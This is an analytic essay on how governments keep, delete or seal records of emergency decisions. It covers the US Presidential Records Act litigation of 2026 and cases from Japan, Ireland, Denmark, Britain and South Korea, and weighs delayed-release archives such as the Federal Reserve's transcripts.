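How long an adviser's words stay sealed depends on when she speaks. If the President restricts confidential advice for the full twelve years, frank advice given in the first month of an eight-year presidency stays closed for almost twenty years, and advice given in the last month stays closed for about twelve. Without the restriction, advice from the last month stays closed for about five years. When she speaks, the adviser can't know whether her advice will be restricted, because the President need not choose the restrictions until he is about to leave office. A seal that ran from the date of the meeting would be easier for her to predict.

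A congressional committee can also get sealed records early if it can't get the information elsewhere, although the present and former Presidents may object. In 2021 the House committee investigating the January 6 attack on the Capitol asked for records from Donald Trump's first term. President Biden declined to support Trump's claim of privilege, and Trump sued and lost. The committee began to receive the disputed papers about a year after the attack.

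A rule Congress added in 2014 bars White House staff from using a private account for official messages unless they copy each message to an official account when they send it or forward it there within 20 days.

### Weak enforcement while the President is in office

Outsiders can do little to make a sitting President follow these rules. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), an appeals court held that judges could not review how a President manages records that he accepts are presidential. The court made one exception in the same litigation in 1993, allowing judges to review guidelines on what counts as a presidential record. Without that exception, the White House could protect any document from FOIA by calling it presidential.

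A President who wants to destroy records that he considers worthless must first get the Archivist's views in writing. If the Archivist thinks Congress might be interested, the Archivist must consult it, and the President must then wait at least 60 days before destroying the records. The wait gives Congress time to object, issue a subpoena or pass a law, but neither Congress nor the Archivist has a veto. The Archivist also has little power to deal with missing papers. Under the Federal Records Act, which covers agencies, he can ask the Attorney General to act when somebody unlawfully removes records. The PRA has no such provision, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted.

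Officials can exploit this weakness by using messages that delete themselves. During Trump's first term, a watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), sued over reports that White House staff were using an app that erased messages after they were read. An appeals court ruled against the group in 2019 and warned judges against "micromanaging" the President's daily operations.

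In March 2025 senior officials discussed imminent air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The public found out because the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had accidentally added the editor of *The Atlantic*, who reported that Waltz had set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four. The 2014 rule gives staff 20 days to forward a message, so a message that disappears after one week may be gone before the deadline.

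The people in the Signal chat were subject to different laws. The PRA covered White House staff such as Waltz, while the Federal Records Act covered department heads such as the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth. American Oversight, another watchdog group, sued under the Federal Records Act. In June 2025 a judge ordered officials to take steps to save messages that had not yet disappeared, but did not order them to try to recover those already gone. How far a court can protect a message may therefore depend on which official's phone it is on.

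A group chat like this one leaves a much fuller record than a telephone call, but only if nobody sets the messages to disappear.

### The Justice Department's case against the PRA

In its opinion of April 1, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the President need not obey the PRA. Its main argument was that Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants it, and that none of them covers a President's papers. The office considered several possible sources of authority:

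- *Oversight.* Congress can demand information that it needs for making laws. But in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about subpoenas for Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court required a careful look at demands for a President's papers. The office argued that the PRA serves no particular planned legislation and takes far more than any bill could need, including records of decisions, such as pardons, that belong to the President alone.
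- *Preservation.* Congress may preserve documents to help it legislate, but the office saw no power to preserve them just for the sake of history.
- *Control of agencies.* Congress creates departments and can abolish them, so it may be able to regulate their files. It did not create the presidency.
- *Spending.* Congress pays for White House computers, but it also pays for the Supreme Court's. The office argued that if paying were enough, Congress could take the justices' papers too.
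- *Helping the President do his job.* The office thought that the PRA burdens him instead.

The office also had to address the 1977 decision in *Nixon v. Administrator*. It argued that the 1974 law was an emergency measure for one President's papers, some of which were in real danger, whereas the PRA applies to every President indefinitely, and that the decision was wrong anyway because the Court had relied on laws about agency records. The office concluded that the faults affected the whole PRA, so no part could survive.

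The strongest part of this argument is that for nearly two centuries Congress bargained with Presidents for their papers and never passed a general law to take them. But in 1978 the office told Congress that the bill raised no substantial separation-of-powers problems, advice it now says "has not withstood the test of time".

The Congressional Research Service pointed out a large omission in the opinion, which never mentions the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress make rules about "Territory or other Property belonging to the United States". The research service also doubted that the PRA is mainly a way for Congress to get documents, which the office assumes when it relies on *Mazars*. The PRA gives Congress no right to a sitting President's records, and only one provision gives it special access to a former President's. The law also says that if a court strikes down any part, the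 rest should stand.

### New instructions for staff

White House Counsel David Warrington's April 2 guidance resembles the old rules in many ways, as the Justice Department pointed out in court. For example, staff may not take records with them when they leave. But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found three gaps in the guidance.

The first was text messages. The guidance describes texting as becoming "akin to speaking every day" and tells staff to keep a text only if it is the sole record of a decision or action, or contains unique information. It also encourages them to copy any unique information into an email or memo. The court recognized that this would leave almost no texts to preserve, because a text is no longer unique once somebody has summarized it. The head of White House information technology said that the system automatically archives texts from work phones,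 but this does not cover personal phones, which the guidance tells staff only to avoid using "whenever possible".

In an emergency, this rule would replace a verbatim record with one participant's summary. Suppose the engineer in the power shutdown example works for the White House and texts a colleague from her own phone, "one in three that alarm is false". The colleague writes in an email that engineering had "some concerns about the data" and deletes the text. He has followed the guidance as he understands it, but an inquiry would learn only that she had doubts, not how strong they were.

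The guidance also doesn't mention records that the President or Vice President creates. The government conceded that records the President makes on a personal device would typically have historical value, yet White House systems would not save them automatically. The guidance gives no procedure for destroying records either, and the government's lawyer could not promise that the President would notify the Archivist first.

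### The injunction and whom it binds

The American Historical Association and American Oversight filed the first of two lawsuits on April 6, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation and CREW later filed the second. Judge John Bates ruled on both on May 20, issuing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that did not finally decide whether the PRA was constitutional. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to win, that they would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favored it.

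Bates thought the PRA was constitutional mainly because of the property clause, which the opinion had ignored. Courts have applied the clause to electricity from federal dams and to wild animals on federal land, and he saw no reason to exclude documents. The government replied that nobody at the founding would have thought of a President's papers as public property. Bates answered that the government generally owns what its employees produce at work, and that Congress could claim ownership of future papers before any President had a right to them.

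This is probably the most vulnerable step in Bates's reasoning. A critic could call it circular, because Congress used the PRA to make the papers public property and then justified the PRA on the grounds that they were public property. His answer depends on the government always having had some claim to the papers, even though it acted for two centuries as if it had none. He compared this claim to federal power over wild animals, which states may regulate until Congress acts.

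Bates also relied on Congress's power to pass laws needed to carry out the powers of any federal officer. In 1882 the Supreme Court used this principle to uphold a ban on government employees soliciting political donations from each other. Bates thought the PRA similarly promoted honest and efficient government, partly by letting each new President see what earlier ones had done. He did not fully answer one of the office's better arguments, the comparison with Supreme Court justices' papers. He said only that Congress could "perhaps" regulate those too, and that a court would have to weigh different interests.

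The injunction orders the White House Office, the National Security Council, the Vice President's office and other named bodies and officials to comply with the PRA and not to rely on the opinion or the guidance. It leaves out several important people and institutions:

- *The President.* Courts generally can't order him about in his official duties. Bates expected to reach many of his records anyway, since staff must preserve what he sends them.
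- *The Vice President.* Bates avoided deciding whether he could give him orders, because he could reach most of the records through the Vice President's staff.
- *The National Archives and the Justice Department.* The plaintiffs had not shown that either was likely to harm them.

If a group like ExComm met today, this injunction would bind the National Security Council staff taking notes. The Secretary of Defense's own notes would normally come under the Federal Records Act, which the opinion does not challenge. The PRA would still apply to the President, but no court order would enforce it against him. If he wrote to the Vice President from a personal phone and neither involved the staff, nobody under the injunction would have a copy to keep. Bates also refused to order officials to tell him if they knew the President had destroyed records, because he thought such an order would be unworkable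 and too intrusive.

The White House filed a notice of compliance on May 28 and appealed on June 2. On June 30 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia paused the rest of the case until the appeal, including any Supreme Court review, is over, partly to spare the White House intrusive demands for evidence. The injunction remained in force. The appeals court scheduled argument before three judges for October 16.

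### Whether a narrower law could survive

Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who worked for President George W. Bush's National Security Council and Justice Department, takes a position between the two sides. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, published on the day of the argument, reported that he thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records. He doubts the constitutionality of what he calls automatic access for Congress and of the presumption that the public will eventually see the records.

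"Automatic" is an overstatement, because a committee must show that it needs the records and a President can still claim privilege. But Edney usefully separates keeping records from opening them. If a court agreed with him about access, it could use the PRA's severability clause to leave the duty to preserve records in place. Advisers would then have less reason to fear early disclosure. But without a default release date, records of a President's mistakes could stay closed for as long as he and his successors found them embarrassing.

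Edney also doubted whether the plaintiffs had standing, the legal right to bring the case. He thought the administration was less interested in standing because it wanted the Supreme Court to decide the main issue while the administration's own lawyers were arguing it.

### Has the PRA prevented another Watergate?

Judge Bates wrote in his opinion that the country had not had another Watergate since Nixon, which suggested to him that the PRA's "sunshine disinfectant" was "working as intended".

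This is very weak evidence. Bates counts one Watergate among the 36 men who had been President by the time Nixon resigned, none of whom had to keep his papers while in office. Seven have served under the PRA. If each had a 1 in 36 chance of a similar scandal and the PRA made no difference, all seven would avoid one with probability (35/36)⁷, or about 82 percent. If the PRA always prevented such scandals, that probability would be 100 percent. A clean record is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the PRA works perfectly as if it does nothing.

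Past compliance with the Presidential Records Act (PRA) may also have been imperfect. In the Iran-Contra affair of the mid-1980s, officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and sent some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. National Security Council staff shredded documents as the affair became public, even though the PRA was in force. Investigators recovered many of the staff's deleted emails from backup copies. Trump later faced charges of obstructing justice over classified documents that he had allegedly kept at his Florida home after his first term. A judge dismissed the case over the prosecutor's appointment, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

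Nixon's case also shows that an investigation can succeed without the PRA. Prosecutors got the Watergate tapes by subpoena at a time when a President's papers were still considered his own property. They needed the tapes to exist and to survive until a court could order their release. The better argument for the PRA is that it makes the survival of records depend less on a President's goodwill. Better evidence for it would be cases in which the PRA preserved a record that a President had wanted to destroy, and that record exposed wrongdoing.

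### Tapes and notes after 1973

No President after Nixon is known to have taped on his scale, though the public did not learn about Kennedy's system until almost ten years after his death. If taping on that scale did stop, the PRA was probably not the cause. The next two Presidents, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, served before the PRA took effect and still owned their papers, but neither is known to have restarted the taping. Both knew that a court had forced Nixon to hand over his tapes and that he had resigned soon afterwards, so fear of a subpoena explains their behavior better than the PRA does.

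Private ownership may have encouraged Presidents to make records by giving them less reason to fear doing so. Kennedy and Nixon taped their advisers when they expected to decide who would hear the tapes. But no one else had any assurance that the tapes would survive.

It is harder to tell whether aides stopped taking notes, though they certainly did not stop altogether. John Bellinger, legal adviser to the National Security Council under George W. Bush, told KJZZ that he and his colleagues sometimes requested Bill Clinton's papers to find out what Clinton had said to foreign leaders and members of Congress. He said a written document was often the only record of what a President and a foreign leader had told each other. Clinton's aides therefore kept writing down important conversations, even though the PRA applied to them. But a government needs notes of what foreign leaders say to conduct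 diplomacy, and an aide could write those carefully while still leaving out a colleague's doubts about the President's plan.

Neither the Justice Department's opinion nor Judge Bates's ruling gave figures for notes or memos from before and after the PRA. Researchers could compare notes of similar meetings under Carter, who owned his papers, and Reagan, who did not. They would have to allow for differences between the two men and their staffs, and they could not learn of doubts that nobody wrote down.

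Counting records from recent decades would not show whether White House staff have become more guarded. Staff now type many remarks that their predecessors in 1978 would have made aloud in a corridor, so the archives can grow even if candor declines.

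## Emergency decisions with missing or deleted records

When an investigator finds no record of an emergency meeting, either nobody made one or somebody later destroyed it. The two problems usually have different causes and remedies. Irish ministers in 2008 and Japanese ministers in 2011 made major decisions without keeping minutes. Messages that Danish and British leaders wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic had disappeared by the time an inquiry asked for them. In South Korea in December 2024, officials failed to make a proper record, then produced a false one and shredded it.

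### Japan's disaster headquarters

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan and led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant. A task force of the prime minister and all his ministers approved the evacuation of people near the reactors and banned food from the area. Its secretariat, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, admitted in January 2012 that it had no minutes of the task force's meetings, according to *No record of Japan nuclear disaster meetings*, an AFP report published by Emirates 24/7.

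The government then checked all 15 bodies it had set up to deal with the disaster. Five had serious gaps in their records, according to Terra Daily's *Five Japan committees keep no disaster records*. Three of the five, including the nuclear task force and the main disaster headquarters, had not kept even brief summaries, and the other two had only partial ones.

Under the nuclear task force's manual, the agency was supposed to take minutes, but the Cabinet Office's draft *Analysis of Causes* (2012) found that the agency did not realize it was the secretariat. The meetings took place at the prime minister's office, so the agency assumed the Cabinet Secretariat was running them. The Cabinet Secretariat said it had only helped with things like seating plans and name plates. The government held a nuclear disaster drill every year, but the drills were scripted and nobody practiced taking minutes.

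In an earlier draft of the analysis, officials also said they were overworked and never caught up on the minutes because no rule set a deadline for writing them afterwards and nobody checked. Staff for a group dealing with power shortages thought its first two meetings had involved no real discussion. Murakami (2012), an official in the Cabinet Office's records division, explained that Japan's public records law requires agencies to document how they reach decisions but does not require minutes of every meeting. The missing minutes were therefore not automatically a breach of the law.

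None of these reasons concerns candor. Officials afraid of being quoted might prefer to blame overwork, but the confusion over who was the secretariat is too specific and embarrassing to be a likely cover story. The Japanese case is a reason not to assume that a missing record means somebody wanted to hide something.

Ministries reconstructed what records they could and published them. According to the minutes of the Public Records Committee's 15th meeting (2012), Deputy Prime Minister Katsuya Okada acknowledged on March 19, 2012, that detailed records of how the government had made its decisions were missing and that critics had found the reconstructions too vague. Investigators could find out what the task force had ordered, but to learn who had argued for what, they had to rely on people's memories and surviving private notes.

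Japan responded by creating the category of "historic emergency". Once the minister for public records declares one with the cabinet's approval, any body that takes or approves policy decisions must record who attended, who spoke and what they said. A body that only shares information or coordinates work must record its activities, such as what it confirmed and what its members did in response. According to Murakami, ministries that write records afterwards should normally finish within three months and should include record-keeping in their drills.

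The government first used this category for COVID-19, on March 10, 2020, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of a meeting with ministry records officers (2020). A flowchart handed out at the meeting sorted bodies by whether they decided policy.

This distinction can leave advice unrecorded. ExComm formally only advised President Kennedy, so on a strict reading the Japanese rules would have required a list of its activities but not a record of who argued for an air strike. The three-month limit is also long enough for hindsight to influence the minutes.

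### Ireland's bank guarantee

On the night of September 29, 2008, Ireland's Taoiseach (prime minister), Brian Cowen, met his finance minister, Brian Lenihan, and about ten officials and advisers. The country's banks were running out of cash, and Anglo Irish Bank was in the worst trouble. By morning the government had promised to cover nearly all the debts of six banks for two years. The guarantee was likely to cost taxpayers almost €30 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Banking Inquiry report*.

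Nobody took official minutes. A parliamentary inquiry later questioned more than twenty witnesses and collected a few personal notes. In *Chapter 7* from the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, Cowen takes responsibility for the lack of a full note and says, "It would be the protection of all of us, if there were."

The inquiry could not settle several basic questions:

- *Whether the banks brought their own draft of the guarantee.* Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official, said they had. The chairman of Allied Irish Banks (AIB) remembered a slip of paper, but his own chief executive said AIB had brought nothing. Bank of Ireland's internal minutes mentioned a draft in preparation, yet its chief executive insisted that no document had existed. The inquiry never saw one.
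- *What the bankers knew when they left.* The two from AIB thought the government would guarantee four banks, while the two from Bank of Ireland thought it would guarantee six.
- *Whether Cowen overruled Lenihan, who had wanted to nationalize Anglo.* Patrick Honohan, who later ran the central bank, said Lenihan had told him so. Other colleagues had never heard this. Cardiff recalled Lenihan saying only that he and Cowen should present a common position. Lenihan had died before the inquiry.

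Minutes would probably have settled the first two questions but not the third, because Cowen and Lenihan talked alone during a break. The most important conversation took place outside the main meeting, as with Kennedy's Oval Office meeting about the missiles in Turkey.

The personal notes were useful but did not end the arguments. Cardiff wrote that AIB's chief executive, Eugene Sheehy, had warned of "disaster – bankruptcy" if the bank could not borrow even overnight, but Sheehy told the inquiry he had not said that. Emails were harder to dispute. One showed that by 9:11 p.m. somebody at the central bank had drafted a press release announcing a guarantee. The guarantee in that draft lasted six months and covered only deposits and lending between banks. Investigators can therefore see how much broader the guarantee became during the night, but not who argued for each extension.

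The Irish case also provides some evidence about candor. Officials had drafted a statement that all the banks were solvent, and the bankers persuaded them to remove it. AIB's chairman, Dermot Gleeson, later said, "I suppose we didn't think some of them were solvent". But Eugene McCague, a lawyer advising the finance department, could not recall anyone saying plainly that night that a bank was insolvent. If he was right, people held back one of the most important doubts in a meeting where nobody was taking minutes.

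The absence of a record clearly did not guarantee frankness, but that does not show that a record would have made the bankers or officials franker. Bankers have commercial reasons to be careful about what they say about a competitor, and officials had relied on the regulator's assurance that the banks were sound. McCague's memory is also hard to check without minutes.

Nothing in the evidence suggests that Cowen's office avoided minutes on purpose. A later Taoiseach, Enda Kenny, repeatedly complained about the lack of papers from the night of the guarantee and said he had asked his officials to look for them. TheJournal.ie asked for a copy of that request and learned that he had made it verbally.

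### Denmark's mink and the prime minister's texts

On the evening of November 3, 2020, a committee of Danish ministers decided to kill every mink in the country because the coronavirus was spreading on mink farms and had mutated. The government had no legal power to order this outside the safety zones around infected farms. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced the cull the next day, and the press reported the legal problem on November 8. The agriculture minister left office over the affair, according to Euronews (2022).

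Minkkommissionen's *Beretning* (2022), the report of a commission of inquiry set up by Parliament, describes how rushed the decision was. The ministers met by video at 9:30 p.m., having received the first papers at 8:12 and the last at 9:24. The papers did not cover killing all the mink. The people the commission questioned agreed that nobody at the meeting had discussed whether doing so was legal.

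The commission also wanted to read text messages from Frederiksen, her top civil servant Barbara Bertelsen, and two other senior aides. It could not, because all four had set their phones to delete texts after 30 days, according to DKNyt's *Politiet skal hjælpe med at genskabe slettede sms'er*. Frederiksen had not filed any of her texts as official documents. She could not say exactly when the automatic deletion began, but her office believed it was on by the summer of 2020, according to DKNyt's *Professor helt efter bogen at Mette F selv skal journalisere*.

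If that is right, nobody switched on the deletion because of the mink. But the prime minister's office could still have saved the messages after it had reason to expect an inquiry. A parliamentary committee began preparing an investigation on November 11, and a text sent on November 3 would not have disappeared until around December 3, about three weeks later. The commission asked ministries to stop routine deletion on April 26, 2021, three days after Parliament created it, according to a document published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament. By then the messages had been gone for almost five months.

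Police experts tried to restore the texts in November 2021, but the messages were lost. On November 23 the justice ministry, Justitsministeriet, asked the police to erase all material from the examination "completely and irrevocably". There may have been good privacy reasons, since the phones presumably held personal messages too. But erasing the material also meant that nobody could later try a better recovery method on whatever the police had copied.

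Frederiksen told Parliament that the government had no interest in hiding anything from the commission. Oluf Jørgensen, a specialist in media law, wrote in a submission to Parliament's legal affairs committee (2021) that the ministry's defense of the deletions avoided or played down the laws that might make them look bad.

The commission found that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading but that she had not known this or intended it. It did not assess whether she had been grossly negligent. The finding about her knowledge may well be right, but the commission had to reach it without the texts between her and her closest aides on November 3 and 4, which are an obvious place to look for evidence of whether anyone had warned her.

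The report covers some surviving texts between Frederiksen and the food minister, and between Bertelsen and the food ministry's top civil servant. These texts probably survived because the minister and the civil servant had kept copies. There were no such copies of messages exchanged only among the four people in Frederiksen's office.

Deleting a message protects its sender less than she might expect, because anyone else in the chat can keep a copy. If each person independently has a 30 percent chance of keeping their messages, the probability that at least one copy of a text between two people survives is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. For a message to a chat of eight people, it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 percent.

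The commission learned much without the missing texts. On the morning of November 4, food ministry officials raised the legal problem at a meeting with other departments. The justice ministry answered with a "working thesis" that the law did allow the cull, but the commission thought this thesis had no proper legal basis. The food ministry objected again shortly before the press conference. Some advisers had been candid about the plan's most important flaw, but their warning did not reach the people making the announcement in time, and greater secrecy would not have fixed that.

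Denmark has since told ministers, special advisers and top civil servants to keep their text messages for 25 years, according to DKNyt's *Ministre og topembedsmænd skal gemme sms'er i 25 år*. The justice ministry said the guidelines followed from the commission's practice and were not an admission that anyone had done wrong in the mink case.

### British and Scottish pandemic messages

Britain's COVID-19 inquiry, chaired by a retired judge, Heather Hallett, had legal power to demand documents. In April 2023 it ordered the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, to produce Boris Johnson's unredacted WhatsApp messages, diaries and notebooks from his time in office. The Cabinet Office went to court, arguing that the inquiry could not demand clearly irrelevant material.

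The High Court rejected this argument in July 2023. An inquiry has to look widely to find what matters, so a valid demand may bring in some irrelevant documents. The Cabinet Office could ask Hallett to return those, but the decision was hers. The case was about who decides what is relevant, and dealt only briefly with whether officials would write less frankly in future.

The inquiry won the case but could not obtain messages that no longer existed. Johnson's messages from the end of January to early June 2020, a period that included the first lockdown decision, were missing from his old phone. He said he had not deleted them. Rishi Sunak, the finance minister during the pandemic, said he had changed phones several times and no longer had his messages.

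Some officials in Scotland routinely deleted messages. The national clinical director, Jason Leitch, wrote that deleting WhatsApps was a "pre-bed ritual", which he later described as a flippant exaggeration. Another senior official, Ken Thomson, reminded colleagues in a group chat that freedom-of-information requests could cover the chat and that they should know how to clear it. The First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, also deleted her messages. She told the inquiry in January 2024 that she had not used WhatsApp to make decisions and that anything important was in the official record.

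Nobody can fully check that last claim without the deleted messages, which would show what Sturgeon had judged unimportant. The inquiry could read some of her exchanges with her chief of staff, who had kept them. These covered both policy and the failings of other politicians, so the boundary between chat and government business was less clear than a rule about filing "important" messages requires.

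In November 2025, the inquiry's report on political decision-making described a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the center of Johnson's government, in which the loudest people got their way and others, particularly women, often went unheard. Candor suffered because of this culture, not because discussions were being recorded.

### South Korea's night of martial law

At about 10:27 p.m. on December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and, about two and a half hours after the declaration, voted to end martial law. South Korea's constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, and the prime minister and relevant ministers to sign the declaration.

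Yoon had called a few ministers to his office that evening, then summoned more to reach the quorum of eleven. According to the presidential office, the cabinet meeting lasted five minutes, from 10:17 to 10:22. When the interior ministry asked for the record, the office replied that it had no summary of what anyone had said.

Yoon's lawyers argued that the cabinet had deliberated. Because the minutes were missing, the Constitutional Court relied on witnesses to assess this claim. When it removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025, it found that there had been no real deliberation because he had not explained the details of the plan or given the ministers a chance to state their views. The prime minister and the ministers had not signed the declaration either.

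A few days after the declaration, a presidential aide drew up a new version of the document with spaces for the missing signatures. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun and Yoon all signed it, as if they had followed the proper procedure on December 3. Han then worried that people would find out when it was made, and asked the aide to treat it as if it had never existed. The aide shredded it. Investigators learned about it from the people involved.

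Han had also testified that he did not remember receiving the martial law documents at the meeting. But security camera footage from the presidential office showed him with papers in his hand, and going over documents with the interior minister after most of the others had left. It also showed him apparently counting how many more ministers they needed for a quorum. The cameras had not been installed to record cabinet business, so nobody at the meeting seems to have thought about them.

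The footage had no sound, so it could not replace minutes. Investigators can say who was in the room, for how long, and who held which paper, but they have only the participants' word for most of what was said. Several ministers said they had objected or expressed concern. Kim testified that some had agreed with Yoon but would not name them. Without minutes, the ministers who did object lack the best evidence that they did so.

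On January 16, 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for his part in the false document and other offenses, including obstructing his own arrest and denying some ministers their right to deliberate. Five days later it sentenced Han to 23 years for perjury and for his role in the insurrection and the false document. On February 19 it sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Both men appealed these first-instance judgments.

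Korean law also allows a president to seal sensitive records for up to 15 years, or 30 if they concern private matters. After Yoon's removal, this power passed to the acting president, Han, who was under suspicion for what he did at the meeting. He could therefore decide which papers about the meeting to seal. The Assembly can open sealed records with a two-thirds vote, and investigators can get a warrant from a senior judge, but a seal still makes their work slower and harder.

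### Whether hidden messages prove the chilling effect

Private messages and notes that come to light after an emergency are often very frank. DKNyt's *Pres på Mølbak kom i fokus i Minkkommissionen* reports that in one message the Danish commission examined, Bertelsen called Kåre Mølbak, the scientific director of the national health institute, a "fej kujon", roughly a craven coward. She thought he should take more responsibility for the decision to kill the mink. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote scathing private notes about the politicians he worked with, and said he had never meant anyone else to read them.

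Defenders of confidentiality can fairly say that these people wrote freely because they did not expect others to read their messages. But private messages differ from recorded meetings in other ways too. Bertelsen would probably not have called Mølbak a coward to his face even if nobody had been taking notes. A message would support the argument that records chill frank advice only if it contained a useful doubt or option that the writer kept out of a meeting because of the record.

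The surviving messages are also a biased sample. When people choose which messages to delete, they remove the ones that worry them most, so the rest may make officials look more careful or more trivial than they were.

Record avoidance suggests that officials think about disclosure, and Thomson's warning about freedom-of-information requests shows this directly. This evidence supports the first premise of the chilling argument, that advisers foresee outside readers, and part of the second, that they change their behavior. It does not show that they gave worse advice. If they moved the same frank discussion to a chat and then deleted it, the group still heard candid advice, though the public lost the record.

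Officials may also avoid records because they fear being held responsible for something they should answer for. The shredded Korean document is the clearest example. It contained signatures and no advice, so destroying it could not have protected anybody's candor. Most cases are less clear, but several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two motives:

| Evidence | Suggests officials were protecting candor | Suggests officials feared accountability |
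|---|---|---|
| What they deleted or kept off the record | Guesses, doubts and rejected options, while the decision and its reasons are on file | Orders, signatures, or proof of who knew what |
| When they began | Long before the emergency, as a general habit | When an inquiry became likely |
| What recovered copies contain | Useful advice missing from the formal discussion | Facts that contradict public statements |
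| How they react to a long seal that inquiries can still open | They go back to recorded channels | They stay away from them |

Timing is the weakest of these tests, because someone can routinely delete messages to be ready for an inquiry. The Danish deletion setting was probably in place months before the mink decision, which makes a cover-up of that decision less likely but does not explain why four people in the same office had chosen it. In Scotland, the best test would be to compare recovered messages with the official record. Sturgeon's account would look strong if the record contained the main reasons for each decision, but not if those reasons appeared only in the messages.

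Researchers could use Denmark's 25-year rule to test the last row of the table. Officials' texts do not become public when they are sent, but a future commission could ask for them. Researchers could count ministers' texts and phone calls before and after the rule, without reading any of the texts. If texting fell sharply and calls rose, officials would seem to be avoiding a record that mainly investigators could read. Some might still fear that an investigator would publish a clumsy but honest remark, so researchers would also need to ask the people ministers called how their conversations had changed.

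## Archives sealed for a fixed number of years

A sealed archive keeps the whole record but opens it only after a period fixed in advance. An adviser may then speak frankly, because her words can do her less harm by the time anyone can publish them. After eight years, for example, she may have changed jobs or retired, and her opponents may have lost interest. Most of the historical value survives the wait, since a historian can learn as much from an adviser's estimate of "one in three" in 2034 as in 2026. The delay most hurts voters and anyone who needs the lessons for the next emergency.

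### How long a seal has to be

Suppose the engineer on the shutdown call is deciding whether to voice a doubt. Speaking up would raise the chance of a right decision from 0.60 to 0.65. She values a right decision at 100, so speaking up is worth 5 to her. If the record opens at once, she expects to lose 7.2 on the same scale by speaking up, so she keeps quiet.

Suppose the group seals the record for eight years, and each year of delay reduces her expected loss from speaking by a tenth, partly because the harm itself shrinks and partly because people care less about distant trouble. Her expected loss is then 7.2 × 0.9⁸, or about 3.1, so she speaks. With a three-year seal it would be 5.2, and with a four-year seal 4.7, so the break-even delay is about three and a half years.

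However, the seal may fail. If she puts the chance of immediate release at *p*, her expected loss is 7.2*p* + 3.1(1 − *p*). That passes 5 when *p* is about 46 percent, so an eight-year seal can work even if it is quite unreliable. A five-year seal stops working at about 25 percent and a twenty-year seal at about 65 percent. Even if the archive never opened officially, she would keep quiet once *p* passed 69 percent. Lengthening the seal therefore adds a lot of protection at first but very little after about twenty years.

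These results depend heavily on how quickly the harm to the adviser from publication fades. If it falls by only 5 percent a year, the harm is still 4.8 after an eight-year seal, and a 9 percent chance of immediate release is enough to silence her. A 60-year-old engineer may have nothing to fear after eight years, while a 30-year-old will still have most of her career ahead of her. A single delay for the whole group therefore protects its oldest members best, although at the Federal Reserve the newcomers were the ones who became more cautious when they expected publication.

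### Delays in use

In practice, delays range from five to thirty years. The Japanese and European figures below come from *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh, 2014) and were current that year.

| Record | What opens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve rate-setting meetings | Lightly edited transcripts, with names | About 5 years |
| Bank of England rate-setting meetings | Transcripts of the second day only | 8 years |
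| Bank of Japan rate-setting meetings | Transcripts | 10 years |
| U.S. presidential records | Confidential advice, if the President restricts it | Up to 12 years after he leaves office |
| South Korean presidential records | Records the president seals | Up to 15 years, or 30 for private matters |
| UK Cabinet papers | Minutes and memoranda | 20 years, formerly 30 |
| Australian Cabinet records | Papers, then the notebooks that record discussion | 20 years for papers, 30 for notebooks |
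| European Central Bank rate-setting meetings | Internal minutes | 30 years |

Australia keeps its notes of what each minister said closed for ten years longer than the papers the ministers were discussing. A group that wants to protect candor could do the same, because readers can use the papers to evaluate a decision without yet knowing which minister had doubts.

The Fed releases each year's transcripts together, so those from January meetings stay sealed longer than those from December meetings. The 2020 transcripts, which came out in January 2026, cover the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) quotes several remarks from late January 2020 that their speakers might now regret. James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, expected the outbreak to be "scary, but temporary". Governor Randal Quarles said some people were reacting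 as if the virus were the "Andromeda Strain", the deadly organism in a science-fiction thriller.

Both men knew that their words would be published under their names, and both had left the Fed by the time that happened. Like the Three Mile Island transcripts, the Fed's are some evidence that officials will say risky things even when they know the record will become public. Jerome Powell, who chaired the meetings, was still in office when the Fed released the transcripts, so a five-year seal can end while an official is still serving.

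The release also has gaps. Axios counts five emergency policy meetings in March 2020, but the Federal Reserve lists only two of them as meetings. The other three were notation votes, for which it lists no transcripts, and a sealed archive can preserve only discussions that were recorded.

The Fed had also used a five-year seal before. In 1964 it began releasing detailed historical minutes after about five years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, and in May 1976 it stopped producing their successor, the Memoranda of Discussion. The page notes that the committee had just expanded its published summaries and sped up their release. But a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act was seeking faster access to the committee's records at the time. The prospect of early release alone may have led members to stop trusting the seal and end the record.

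### Warsh's review for the Bank of England

In March 2014 the Bank of England confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it taped meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who set British interest rates. Staff erased the tapes after using them to check the minutes, according to the Bank's *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings*. The Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, whether it should keep transcripts and publish them later. He listened to recordings and interviewed all the current members and those who had served since 2007.

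Warsh began with four aims: sound decisions, effective communication, accountability and an accurate history. He argued that they conflict only if a central bank tries to achieve them all at once. The public needs to know the decision and the reasons for it immediately, but it takes years to judge whether the members decided well, and historians can wait even longer.

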